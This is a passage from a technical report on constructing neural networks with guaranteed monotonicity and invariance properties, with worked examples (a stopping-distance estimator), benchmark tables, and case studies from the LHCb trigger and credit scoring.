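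They therefore recommend a layer that accepts weights of either sign. It separates the positive weights W⁺ from the negative weights W⁻ and computes

output = W⁺ ReLU(x) + W⁻ ReLU(−x) + b

When x rises, the first term cannot fall. The second term cannot fall either, because ReLU(−x) cannot rise and is multiplied by a negative weight. With a single weight of −3, for example, the output without the bias is −3 at x = −1 and 0 at x = 2. The guarantee now comes entirely from the formula, so a reviewer does not need to check the signs of the stored weights, but must check that the deployed code uses this formula in every layer.

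### Adding a straight line

All these designs restrict each layer. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, restrict the network as a whole instead. They developed the method to select particle collisions at CERN. Let g be a network whose output never changes by more than λ per unit of change in any one input. They add a straight line for every input that should be monotonic:

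f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the monotonic inputs)

If one of those inputs rises by d, g can fall by at most λd while the added linear term rises by λd, so their total, f, cannot fall. Equivalently, g's slope in that input lies between −λ and λ, so f's lies between 0 and 2λ. For the stopping distance, the sum would contain the speed readings, the mass and −μ.

The number λ is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Engineers have to keep g within this limit for every value of the weights, and they use a method similar to reparameterization. The code adds up the sizes of all the weights leaving each input or unit. If that total is at most c, raising the value of the input or unit by 1 changes the next layer's units by at most c in total. If the activation function does not amplify changes, raising an input by 1 can then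 change the output of a network with three layers of weights by at most c × c × c. So for λ = 8, c is 2. If the weights leaving a unit are 1.5, −2 and 0.5, their sizes add up to 4, so the code halves all three. Training adjusts the original weights, but the network always calculates with the scaled ones, and the finished product contains only those.

The limit on g's rate of change has to be measured against the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs (the 1-norm), not the straight-line distance. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) explains that a limit based on straight-line distance restricts the slopes jointly. For f to be flat in two inputs at once, g must have a slope of −λ in both, which such a limit would rule out.

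ReLU is also a poor choice here. It passes on either the full change or none of it, so a network with tightly limited weights loses slope from layer to layer. With λ = 1, such a network cannot fit |x|. Nolte and colleagues use GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each one. Sorting only reorders the values, so it never weakens a change. With GroupSort and suitably scaled weights, the design can approximate any monotonic function whose slopes stay within its limits.

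Kim and Lee point out that the network cannot fit data that change faster than λ permits. In R4's formula, for an aircraft landing at 70 m/s with μ at 0.10, an extra 1 m/s adds about 72 m to the distance, while lowering μ to 0.09 adds about 277 m. A single λ for raw speed and raw friction would therefore be far too tight for one or far too loose for the other. Kitouni and colleagues note that rescaling the inputs gives each its own limit in the original units.

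In return, the engineers also get a guaranteed limit on how far a small sensor error can move the estimate. The restriction also makes the network less likely to fit noise. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on noisy samples of a logarithm, leaving out part of the range. Unconstrained networks followed the noise and behaved unpredictably where data were missing. The monotonic networks kept rising or stayed level, even when the last few points trended downward.

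### When only some inputs have a required direction

R1 covers all five inputs, but if the engineers add brake temperature with no rule about its effect, the network must be partially monotonic. With the straight-line method, they leave temperature out of the sum. With non-negative weights, they let the weights from temperature to the first layer take any sign and keep the other constraints. Raising the speed while the temperature stays fixed still cannot lower any unit's output, because the temperature's contribution is constant, like a bias.

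An unconstrained input can also pass through its own ordinary network first. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe such a design, and Kim and Lee build every hidden layer with separate groups of units. Information can flow from the unconstrained inputs into the monotonic part, but not the other way. A reviewer should check that every route from a monotonic input to the output passes only through non-negative weights and non-decreasing functions.

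Preprocessing can break this rule without any change to the network. If it adds the aircraft's kinetic energy as an unconstrained input, speed and mass can also affect the output through that input, and the guarantee for both is lost. The reviewer therefore has to trace each input back to the sensor.

Inputs that always change together cause a different problem. Kitouni and colleagues warn against requiring an output to rise with both x₁ and x₂ when x₂ always equals −x₁. One input then can't rise without the other falling, so the guarantee doesn't cover any change that actually occurs. Vidot's brake counts, where one count falls whenever another rises, are close to this case.

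### How accurate the designs are

Sartor and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on five public datasets. Three were for classification: COMPAS (4 of 13 inputs monotonic), heart disease (2 of 13), and loan defaults (5 of 28). The other two were for predicting cars' fuel economy (Auto MPG, 3 of 7) and feedback on blog posts (8 of 280). They took most of their training settings from Runje and Shankaranarayana without further tuning. The table gives the results for the neural designs described here, measured by accuracy for the three classification tasks (higher is better) and by error for the other two (lower is better).

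| Design | COMPAS, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Loan defaults, accuracy | Auto MPG, mean squared error | Blog feedback, root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 89% | 65.2% | 10.31 | 0.154 |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 75% | 64.9% | 10.14 | 0.163 |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 89% | 65.3% | 8.37 | 0.154 |
| Exponentiated weights (Kim and Lee) | 69.3% | 88% | 65.0% | 7.44 | 0.150 |
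| Limited slope plus a straight line | 69.3% | 90% | 65.4% | 7.58 | 0.160 |
| Weights of either sign (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5% | 94% | 65.4% | 7.34 | 0.149 |

The newest design is first or joint first in every column, but often by less than the variation between runs. On Auto MPG, its error was 7.34 ± 0.46, compared with 7.44 ± 1.20 for Kim and Lee's design. Its lead is clear only on the heart disease data. The min-max network is clearly the weakest, which fits its reputation for being hard to train.

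Differences between experiments can be larger than differences between designs. On COMPAS, Liu and colleagues' networks without negative weights scored two points below the sigmoid version in the table, while the table's top five designs are within 0.3 points of one another. Reporting practices also vary. Runje and Shankaranarayana ran each network ten times and averaged the best five runs.

The comparison also contains no unconstrained neural network, so it cannot show how monotonicity affects accuracy. The engineers have to measure that on their own landings, by training the same network with and without the constraint. The constraint may allow a smaller network. When predicting loan defaults, Runje and Shankaranarayana needed 177 weights to match the accuracy that Liu and colleagues reached with 8,502.

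### Using monotonicity to make later proofs cheaper

A network that satisfies R1 is also unusually easy to analyse. Suppose that, allowing for sensor errors, an aircraft's speed is between 68 and 72 m/s, its mass between 59 and 61 tonnes and the friction coefficient between 0.20 and 0.25. As in the comparison with a reference model, the network's output reaches its extremes at the easiest and hardest of these landings. Running the network on those two landings therefore gives the exact range of its output, apart from rounding. Finding that range for an ordinary network would require a verifier.

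Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) extend this to functions that both rise and fall, in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*. Their network is the difference between two monotonic ones, P − Q. Over any box of inputs, its output lies between

P(lowest corner) − Q(highest corner) and P(highest corner) − Q(lowest corner)

These bounds are always valid, but they may be too wide to be useful. For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. With P = x and Q = 2 × max(x − 1, 0), the bounds are −2 and 2. With P = min(x, 1) and Q = max(x − 1, 0), the function is the same but the bounds are −1 and 1. No choice of P and Q gives narrower bounds, because the width is never less than the total amount the function rises and falls, which is 2 here.

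Fingerhut and colleagues therefore add the width of the bounds to the loss as a penalty, so that training favors splits that keep the bounds narrow. Without this penalty, the bounds were about 1.8 times as wide as the network's actual range of outputs. With a well-chosen penalty, their width was within 0.5% of the theoretical minimum. In an eight-layer network, calculating the bounds this way was 256 times faster than using CROWN, a standard verification method, and gave tighter bounds. A refined version of CROWN gave slightly tighter bounds still but took 20,600 times as long.

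The method gave loose bounds on shallow networks. With two layers, its bounds were almost six times as wide as the actual range, while an older method's were within 8% of it. Too strong a penalty also reduces accuracy, and in one test it cut the share of variation the network explained from 99.99% to 86%. A difference of two monotonic networks is not monotonic, so this design cannot implement R1. It would suit a component whose output has no required direction but whose range must be proved often.

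*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* uses monotonic networks to prove that an entire system stays safe. The network acts as a barrier certificate, a function that gives each state of the system a score. Starting states must score δ or less, where δ is a chosen threshold, and unsafe states must score more than δ. No single step may take the system from a score of δ or less to a score above δ. A system that meets these conditions can never reach an unsafe state.

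Checking the conditions for every state of a large system is normally impractical. If the system and the score are both monotonic, engineers can divide the states into boxes and check only the corners. For the condition on steps, they take each box whose lowest corner scores δ or less, simulate one step from its highest corner, and confirm that the new state also scores δ or less. Every other state in the box then passes, because one step takes it to a state no higher than the one reached from the highest corner, and a lower state never has a higher score.

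The paper introduces Max-Monotone Networks, which build on Sill's design, to compute the score. Each branch takes the largest of several sums with non-negative weights and passes it through a small monotonic network, and the output is the smallest result from any branch. One branch simply takes the largest of the system's variables. For a simulated network of oscillators based on a model power grid, with 13,659 state variables, the method found a certificate in about 13 minutes using 13,666 simulated samples. On two smaller problems, a plain non-negative network and a classical min-max network of similar size found none within 12 hours. That result concerns how easily these two networks train, and the paper does not conclude that they are less expressive.

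The method works only if the system itself is monotonic and any state higher than an unsafe one is also unsafe. These assumptions are reasonable for overheating brakes, but not for an aircraft that can fly both too fast and too slowly. Even a small problem can also need many boxes. One traffic model with two variables needed 103,000 for a proof that covered a single step ahead.

### Choosing a construction

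For R1, non-negative weights with mixed activations are a sensible first choice, because a reviewer can check the signs with a simple search and the network is otherwise ordinary. The stopping-distance network has two hidden layers, one fewer than the four-layer proofs assume. A third hidden layer of 32 units would add 1,056 weights, but the engineers need to add it only if accuracy suffers. Runje and Shankaranarayana got their best results with far fewer layers than their theorem allows for.

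| Construction | What a reviewer inspects | Functions it can represent | Difficulty of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with ReLU | Signs of all weights; directions of the inputs | Convex monotonic functions only | Moderate; sensitive to starting values |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | The same | Any continuous monotonic function over a bounded range, with four layers | Hard; units get stuck where the curve is flat |
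| Min-max network | Signs of all weights; the maximum and minimum operations | Any continuous, differentiable monotonic function | Hard; smooth versions help |
| Non-negative weights with mixed activations | Signs of all weights; that every activation is non-decreasing | Any continuous monotonic function over a bounded range | Moderate; engineers choose the share of each activation |
| Non-positive weights with ReLU | Signs of all weights; that the number of layers is even | The same, with four layers | Hard unless the biases start at suitable values |
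| Weights of either sign (Sartor and colleagues) | The formula in every layer; no signs to check | The same, with four layers | Easy; standard starting values worked |
| Limited slope plus a straight line | The size of the weights in each layer; that the line's slope is at least g's limit | Monotonic functions with slopes of at most 2λ | Moderate; needs a suitable λ, rescaled inputs and GroupSort |
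| Max-Monotone Network | Signs of all weights; the maximum and minimum operations | Any continuous monotonic function with bounded slopes, over a bounded range | Worked well for safety certificates; untested on the prediction tasks above |

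## Two monotonic networks in use: particle physics and credit scoring

Kitouni and colleagues developed the straight-line design for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that studies particles containing a beauty quark. LHCb has used it since 2022 to choose which collisions to record. The US credit bureau Equifax sells lenders a monotonic network called NeuroDecision for credit scoring. Physicists and lenders both have to explain their networks' decisions to people who did not train them, though neither system needs a safety certificate.

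### Why physicists wanted the score to rise

Bunches of protons cross in the LHCb detector about 30 million times a second, and the experiment can store roughly 100,000 of these events each second. A program called the trigger decides which to keep. Its first stage runs on about 500 graphics processors and passes on about one event in 30. The second stage reconstructs each remaining event in full and keeps about one in ten. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) point out in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* that nobody can recover an event the trigger discards.

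Particles containing a beauty quark typically fly up to a centimetre before they decay. Their decay products therefore come from a point away from the collision, and also tend to have high transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam). When tracks seem to come from the same decay, the trigger combines them into a candidate, which a network then scores.

When Kitouni and colleagues trained an ordinary network for this task, it learned to reject the most displaced candidates. The simulated training data supported this, because few beauty particles live longer than about 10 picoseconds, while ordinary particles that hit the detector material can produce what looks like a decay even further out. But as with the asthma patients, the real pattern in the data was wrong for the intended use. The longest-lived particles are often the most interesting to study, and some theories of dark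 matter predict unknown particles that live longer still. Nobody can include undiscovered particles in a training set, so the physicists had to specify that more displacement or more transverse momentum must never lower the score, other things being equal.

The physicists also wanted small changes in the inputs to have only a small effect on the score, because the detector's calibration drifts and the simulation is imperfect. The straight-line design meets both requirements by construction, since it starts from a network with a limited slope.

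### The networks and what they replaced

The first-stage network in Kitouni and colleagues' paper has four inputs and three layers of 20 units. It replaced boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no rules, and ran four times faster. Decision trees can also be monotonic, but their scores change in jumps. The trigger's efficiency (the share of wanted decays it keeps) can then change abruptly with momentum, so physicists have difficulty correcting their measurements.

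In simulations of a simplified version with two inputs, the constraints lowered overall efficiency by a few per cent but kept efficiency nearly uniform for lifetimes above a few picoseconds, where the unconstrained network's efficiency fell.

The second stage has one network for candidates made of two tracks and another for candidates made of three. Delaney and colleagues give both networks four hidden layers, of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units, with about 5,000 weights in each network. The original two-track network had to be monotonic in four of its nine inputs, and the three-track network in seven of 17. In *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (2023), Schulte, Delaney and colleagues set the limits on the slope at 1.75 and 2.0 after trying a range of values. They wanted limits low enough that a change within the detector's measurement error could not alter the score much.

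The earlier decision trees had a reported efficiency of around 80% across various decays. In simulation, the new networks kept about 80% of one type of decay at high transverse momentum, even with half the planned output. We can't tell from these two figures which method is better, because they cover different decays and running conditions. But *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the new networks outperform the old trees.

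### What happened when the detector was running

The guarantee covers the network's inputs, but the physicists mainly cared about the particle's lifetime, which is not an input. The second-stage networks receive stand-ins for it, such as how clearly each track misses the collision point. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes in the LHCb topological b trigger*, acknowledge that they cannot formally guarantee a score that rises with lifetime. A longer flight also changes inputs that the score is not required to rise or fall with, including the measure of flight distance. Delaney and colleagues had already seen a small drop in efficiency at very large displacements in simulation, and attributed it to changes in these unconstrained inputs.

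The drop was more serious in real data. *Real-time analysis for studies of charge parity and lepton flavour violation* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the second stage's efficiency in 2024 was lower than expected overall and fell rapidly for lifetimes above 5 picoseconds. The experiment now records an average of 5.3 visible collisions each time the bunches cross, up from 1.1 before the upgrade. Software can mistakenly combine tracks from two of these collisions into one candidate, which then appears to have flown a long way. Such false candidates dominated the long-lifetime part of the training data, and the networks learned to reject them using the unconstrained inputs, without violating the monotonicity guarantee.

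For 2025, the team added a training penalty for any correlation between score and lifetime. They also changed the mix of simulated decays and no longer required the two-track network to be monotonic in the candidate's transverse momentum or in the sum of its tracks' transverse momenta. The network remained monotonic in the smaller of the two tracks' momenta and in the smaller of the two values measuring how clearly each track misses the collision point.

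Gooding found higher efficiency in early 2025 data for all three decays examined, with the largest gain in a decay that produces no electrons or muons. Because the team made several changes at once, and the detector's tracking had also improved, the result does not show how much any one change helped. Dropping the requirements also means that the guarantee no longer covers even a simple rise in one track's momentum, because the sum rises with it.

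Albrecht and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty on simulated decays. The table shows how much efficiency fell per extra picosecond of lifetime above 4 picoseconds, in percentage points.

| Training | Two-track network | Three-track network |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Distance correlation | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Moment decomposition | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Distance correlation, the method Gooding describes for 2025, penalises any dependence between score and lifetime. It flattened the curve partly by lowering efficiency at intermediate lifetimes. Moment decomposition allows the score to rise at short lifetimes, where the trigger needs to reject ordinary collisions, and it improved efficiency at long lifetimes. The authors prefer it, although the uncertainty on its three-track result (±0.55) is large. Both methods are training penalties, so neither guarantees how the score will vary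 with lifetime.

Gooding also found that the first stage kept about three times as many decays of one type in early 2024 as in the previous run. Most of the increase came from removing an older hardware filter that had discarded many low-momentum particles, so it does not measure the network's own performance.

The best evidence for the slope limit comes from two related networks that identify muons and electrons in the first stage. They have limited slopes but no straight line, so they are not monotonic. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares them with otherwise identical networks whose slopes were effectively unlimited. In simulation under normal conditions, the two kinds performed identically, and small distortions hardly affected either.

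The difference appeared only under severe distortion. When the researchers shifted two layers of the muon detector 20 mm in opposite directions, the limited network kept 83% of muons and the other kept 75%. With electron showers 30% wider than normal, the figures were 81% and 76%. A tighter limit would have made the limited network more robust to large distortions but less accurate under normal conditions. Each network has only about 500 weights and takes less than 0.1 microseconds per event, out of about 13 microseconds for the whole first stage.

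### What a reviewer could inspect at LHCb

A reviewer has to check the weights and the slope of the straight line, and also know which inputs the line includes and which scaling rule the code uses. Kitouni and colleagues limit the total size of the weights leaving each input or unit. Casais Vidal and colleagues limit each first-layer weight separately, and the total size of the weights entering each later unit. Both rules are valid, but a check written for one could wrongly reject a network that uses the other.

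The guarantee also depends on preprocessing. The second-stage code takes logarithms of some inputs and replaces extreme values with the nearest end of an accepted range. Neither step reverses the order of an input's values, so the guarantee still holds. But once displacement passes the upper end of its range, further increases no longer raise the score.

The list of monotonic inputs should come from the code or its specification, because summaries can be wrong. The talk *Faster, more efficient, more robust* (Poluektov, 2025) describes the second-stage networks as monotonic in flight distance, but the tables from Delaney and colleagues and from Albrecht and colleagues list no required direction for that input.

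LHCb also keeps useful change records. One of them, *New tuning for the topological beauty trigger*, describes an earlier update that cut the output from 157,000 to about 11,600 events a second. It mentions a new slope limit and a reassessment of the monotonic inputs, but it does not list those inputs or explain the choices. Saur (2025) says in *LHCb HLT software and GPU algorithm* that experts must review every code change before it enters the trigger. For a trace link, they would also need to record why each input has its required direction and why the team later removed some of those requirements.

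### Why a lender needs consistent reasons

In credit scoring, the requirement comes from the law. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must also describe factors the lender actually considered.

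One way to find the reasons is to change each input in turn to its most favourable value and pick the inputs that improve the score most. These reasons can mislead the applicant if the score is not monotonic. Suppose an applicant who uses 60% of their available credit scores 640. At 40% the score would be 670, but at 20% it would be 630. A lender could truthfully tell the applicant that they use too much credit, and the applicant could then pay off most of the debt and get a lower score.

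If the score never falls as credit use falls, this cannot happen while the other inputs stay fixed. The lowest credit use is also the most favourable for every applicant, so the lender will not tell one person that their credit use is too high and another that it is too low.

Monotonicity does not determine which reasons matter most. Suppose a score depends only on the worse of two ratings, and an applicant has the same poor rating on both. Improving either rating alone would not change the score, so the method above gives no reason, even though improving both would improve the score. The lender therefore has to test the method for choosing reasons separately from the network.

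Equifax says its NeuroDecision neural network complies with these rules. Monotonicity alone cannot establish compliance, because the law also covers the accuracy and wording of the notice sent to the applicant.

### Three ways to make a credit score monotonic

Equifax's approach has several variants, which offer different levels of assurance. The first removes negative paths. A path runs from an input through the hidden units to the output, and its sign is the sign of its weights multiplied together. Suppose higher income should never lower the score, and income reaches the output by two paths:

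path A: 2 × 0.5 = 1

path B: −1 × 0.4 = −0.4

The score rises by 0.6 per unit of income when both hidden units are active, but falls by 0.4 when only the unit on path B is active. Setting path B's first weight to zero prevents this decrease. If every remaining path has the required sign and no activation function decreases, the score must be monotonic. Fixed code can apply this step to any set of trained weights, so monotonicity is guaranteed by construction, though the step may reduce accuracy.

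The second variant trains a network, checks whether the required relation holds, and, if it does not, adjusts the network and repeats. The assurance this provides depends entirely on the check. Confirming the sign of every path would prove the property for that network, but comparing scores for a sample of applicants would not.

The third, which Equifax describes in a patent, adds a Lagrangian term to the training objective, which only approximates the constraint. The term is a weighted penalty like the one Liu and colleagues used, so the network still needs a separate proof after training that it satisfies the constraint.

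| Variant | Guarantee by construction? | What a reviewer should inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing negative paths | Yes, if the removal step always runs last | The removal code and the signs of the remaining paths |
| Adjusting until the relation holds | No | The check, its coverage and its result for the installed network |
| Approximate Lagrangian term | No | A separate proof for the installed network |

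A lender's reviewer therefore needs to know which variant produced the installed network, because the word "monotonic" in a product description could refer to any of them.

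## Making the output ignore changes that should not matter

R1 limits the direction in which the estimate may move, while R3 requires it to stay the same whatever the order of the three speed readings. Many systems have requirements like R3. A classifier should recognise a pedestrian anywhere in the picture, and a program that predicts a molecule's energy should give the same answer however the molecule is rotated.

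To write such a requirement exactly, engineers list the transformations it covers. For R3, these are the six possible orders of three readings. Let g be any transformation on the list and g·x the input after that transformation. For every g on the list and every input x, a function f is

invariant if f(g·x) = f(x)

equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x)

The stopping distance has to be invariant, but a detector that draws a box around each pedestrian has to be equivariant, because the box should move with the pedestrian when the picture shifts.

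Mathematicians call the list of transformations a group if it includes leaving the input alone, if applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying one on the list, and if each has a transformation on the list that undoes it. The six orders form a group, and so do all the rotations of a picture.

### Four ways to build it in

The simplest method converts every input to a standard form before it reaches the network. For R3, that means sorting the readings:

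```
a, b, c = sort(s1, s2, s3)              # [R3] lowest, middle, highest
raw     = network([a, b, c, m, -mu])
```

Sorting turns readings of 72, 74 and 70 m/s into 70, 72 and 74 whatever order they arrive in, so the network always receives the same input. It can still learn any function that ignores the order.

Rotations are harder to standardise. Code could turn every object until its longest side is horizontal, but a nearly square object has no clear longest side. A tiny difference in its shape could then rotate its standard form by 90 degrees and abruptly change the output.

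Engineers can instead run an ordinary network f on every transformed version of the input and take the average:

F(x) = [f(g₁·x) + f(g₂·x) + … + f(gₙ·x)] / n

To prove that F is invariant, suppose the input has undergone some transformation h from the list. The code then averages f(g₁·h·x), f(g₂·h·x) and so on. Each combination gᵢ·h is on the list, because the list is a group. The combinations are all different, because if two were the same, undoing h would make two different gᵢ equal. The n combinations are therefore the original list in another order, so the average does not change.

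The proof fails if the code leaves out some of the transformations, so a reviewer has to check that the list is complete. For an equivariant output, the code also has to reverse each transformation on the network's output before averaging.

Averaging takes six runs for three readings but more than 3.6 million for ten. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, avoid this cost by applying the same function φ to each element and adding up the results:

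f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ))

Reordering the elements only reorders the terms of a sum, so the total stays the same. The second function, ρ, receives nothing but that total, so its output stays the same too. (Computers round each addition, which can make the totals differ very slightly.)

For R3, take φ(x) = (x, x²), which gives two totals:

70 + 72 + 74 = 216

70² + 72² + 74² = 4,900 + 5,184 + 5,476 = 15,560

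Every order of the three readings gives 216 and 15,560. The function ρ would take these two numbers along with the mass and friction. It could use the two numbers to calculate the average speed, 72 m/s, and the spread of the readings.

If φ outputs only x and x², the network cannot work out the median, which R4 needs. Readings of 70, 72 and 74 give the same two totals as readings of about 69.7, 73.15 and 73.15, but the first set has a median of 72 and the second has a median of 73.15. Adding x³ to φ solves this, because three such totals determine three readings apart from their order. The third totals for these two sets differ by only about 9 in 1.1 million, so the engineers should first subtract a typical speed from each reading. In practice, φ and ρ are usually small networks that learn suitable features during training.

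Zaheer and colleagues proved that every order-invariant function has this form if the elements come from a countable set, such as the whole numbers. For real numbers, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size, which is enough for three sensors. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) restates the fixed-size result as universal approximation of continuous order-invariant functions.

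Pooling is most useful when the number of elements varies. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up as many as ten digits and then tested them on up to 100. The pooled network performed much better on the longer lists than recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. R3 always has three readings, so sorting is the better choice.

The remaining method is to make the network use the same weights in several places. Zaheer and colleagues proved that a standard layer with one input and one output per element is equivariant to reordering only if it computes

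outputᵢ = activation(λxᵢ + γ × (sum of all the inputs))

with the same λ and γ for every element. With λ = 1, γ = −1/3 and no activation function, readings of 70, 72 and 74 give −2, 0 and 2, which is how far each sensor is from the average. If two readings change places, their outputs do too.

A convolutional network slides a small filter across an image, using the same weights at every position, and produces a map of the filter's responses. If the image shifts, the map shifts with it, so adding up the whole map gives a number that does not depend on the object's position.

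Cohen and Welling's group-equivariant network extended this to rotations and reflections, as *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) briefly describes. In the simplest case, the network applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, to produce four response maps. Turning the picture by 90° turns each map and moves it into the next one's place. Later layers share their weights in a matching pattern, and adding up all four maps at the end gives an invariant output. Quarter turns are exact on a square grid of pixels, but other angles require estimating values between pixels.

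| Method | What a reviewer inspects | Computing cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | The code that sorts or aligns the input | One short step | The output can jump where the standard form is ambiguous |
| Averaging | That the list of transformations is complete | One run of the network per transformation | Impractical for long lists |
| Pooling | That every element goes through the same φ, and none bypasses the sum | Similar to an ordinary network | φ must produce enough totals |
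| Weight sharing | Every layer and every step between layers | Grows with the number of orientations | One unsuitable step breaks the guarantee |

### How image networks lose shift invariance

The output of most convolutional networks depends on an object's position, though engineers long assumed it did not. This happens because the networks shrink their response maps between layers to save computation, often by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block.

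*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example. Max-pooling the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one step, with the last value moved to the front, gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, which pools to 1, 1, 1, 1. The pooled values add up to 2 before the shift and 4 after it, so even summing them does not restore invariance.

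Taking the maximum of each overlapping pair of neighbouring values is harmless. For the original signal, this gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Keeping only every other value afterwards causes the problem, because a one-step shift changes which values are kept. A two-step shift is harmless, but each further halving doubles the distance an image must move for the result to stay the same.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's answer, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. When they placed a small copy of each photograph on a black background and moved the copy by one pixel, ResNet50, a widely used network, changed its answer for 20% or 29% of images, depending on which software library supplied the network. When they instead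 moved the edges of a crop by one pixel, the figures were 6% and 14%.

Developers had trained these networks on randomly shifted crops. Azulay and Weiss found that this taught the networks to ignore shifts mainly in pictures like those in the training set, where photographers tend to centre the subject. A network that never skipped values was exactly invariant on small images, but it required too much computation for large ones.

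To remedy this, Zhang blurs the map slightly before shrinking it. In the example, the first result becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the second becomes 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. For ResNet50, blurring raised the share of consistent answers by up to 2.1 percentage points and accuracy by up to 0.9 points.

The two blurred results have the same total, 3, but the next layer can make the totals differ again. If it subtracts 0.75 from each value and applies ReLU, the totals become 0.5 and 0. In the revised version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss say this is why blurring only partly solves the problem. With small images on a background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the blurred networks' answers.

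### Restoring exact shift invariance

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) presents adaptive polyphase sampling, which chooses the values to keep based on the content of the map. In the example, the choice is between 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1. The method keeps the set with the larger sum of squares, here 1, 1, 1, 1. Shifting the signal changes which positions the two sets occupy but not the values in them, so the method makes the same choice. The values in the chosen set may still be shifted, so the network has to average over all positions at the end.

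With ordinary downsampling, a smaller network, ResNet-18, gave the same answer for 80.4% of ImageNet images after they were shifted. The new method raised this to 100% and increased accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. On a set of small images, consistency was 100% even before training, as expected if the property does not depend on the weights.

A shift can still change the result in one case, when two different sets have equal sums of squares and the code breaks the tie by taking the first. In versions that also blurred the maps, this happened for 2 and 10 of the 50,000 test images. A reviewer should read the tie-breaking rule as carefully as the main one.

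*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed rule with a learned one and keeps the exact guarantee. Singh and colleagues instead centre the sampling on the map's largest value. They report 100% consistency on three datasets of small images. Their proof assumes that the largest value moves with the image, so the code again needs a safe rule for ties.

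All these guarantees apply to whole-pixel shifts in which whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge. But when a real camera turns, part of the scene leaves the picture, new material enters, and objects usually move by a fraction of a pixel.

Chaman and Dokmanić also tested more realistic shifts on small images by filling the borders with zeros and cropping at random. Their networks' consistency fell from 100% to between 92.5% and 96.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.4% for ordinary networks. They note that a wide enough blank border would prevent this drop but would require more memory and computation.

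*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) addresses fractional shifts in a vision transformer, which combines information from all parts of the picture at once. Michaeli and Soudry redesigned every layer to avoid the distortions that shrinking introduces. The table gives their ImageNet results for wrap-around shifts.

| Network | Accuracy | Same answer after a whole-pixel shift | Same answer after a half-pixel shift | Training time |
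|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free network does not quite reach 100% because Michaeli and Soudry kept a standard activation function. A polynomial activation would have made the mathematics exact but considerably reduced accuracy. Their network was also more robust to realistic crops than the others they tested, though this robustness is not guaranteed.

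The wording of a requirement therefore determines whether engineers can trace it to the sampling layer. They can do this for "The classification shall not change when the image shifts by a whole number of pixels with wrap-around", but they have to support "The classification shall not change when the camera moves" with tests instead.

### When a network ignores too much

A digit reader that ignores all rotations cannot tell 6 from 9, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. More training data would not help, since the structure forces the network to give both the same answer.

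If a digit reader gives exactly the same answer after any image is rotated by up to 30°, it must also give the same answer after repeated rotations, and six 30° turns make a 6 into a 9. Exact invariance to small rotations therefore implies invariance to all rotations. Engineers who want the reader to tolerate slightly tilted digits need a different kind of requirement, such as a limit on how fast the score may change with the angle, or a test on tilted samples.

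Sometimes an extra input solves the problem. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how solid objects fall and collide. Rotating such a scene normally changes what happens, because gravity still points down, so they included the direction of gravity in the input and rotated it with everything else. Similarly, a line printed under each digit would distinguish a 6 from a 9 however the image was rotated.

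Position can also be useful information. Azulay and Weiss warn that forcing a network to ignore it may reduce accuracy when photographers usually place the subject in the same part of the frame.

### Symmetry that a network learns

Developers often use data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data, instead of building in a symmetry. This makes violations of the symmetry rarer, but the finished network has nothing that prevents them.

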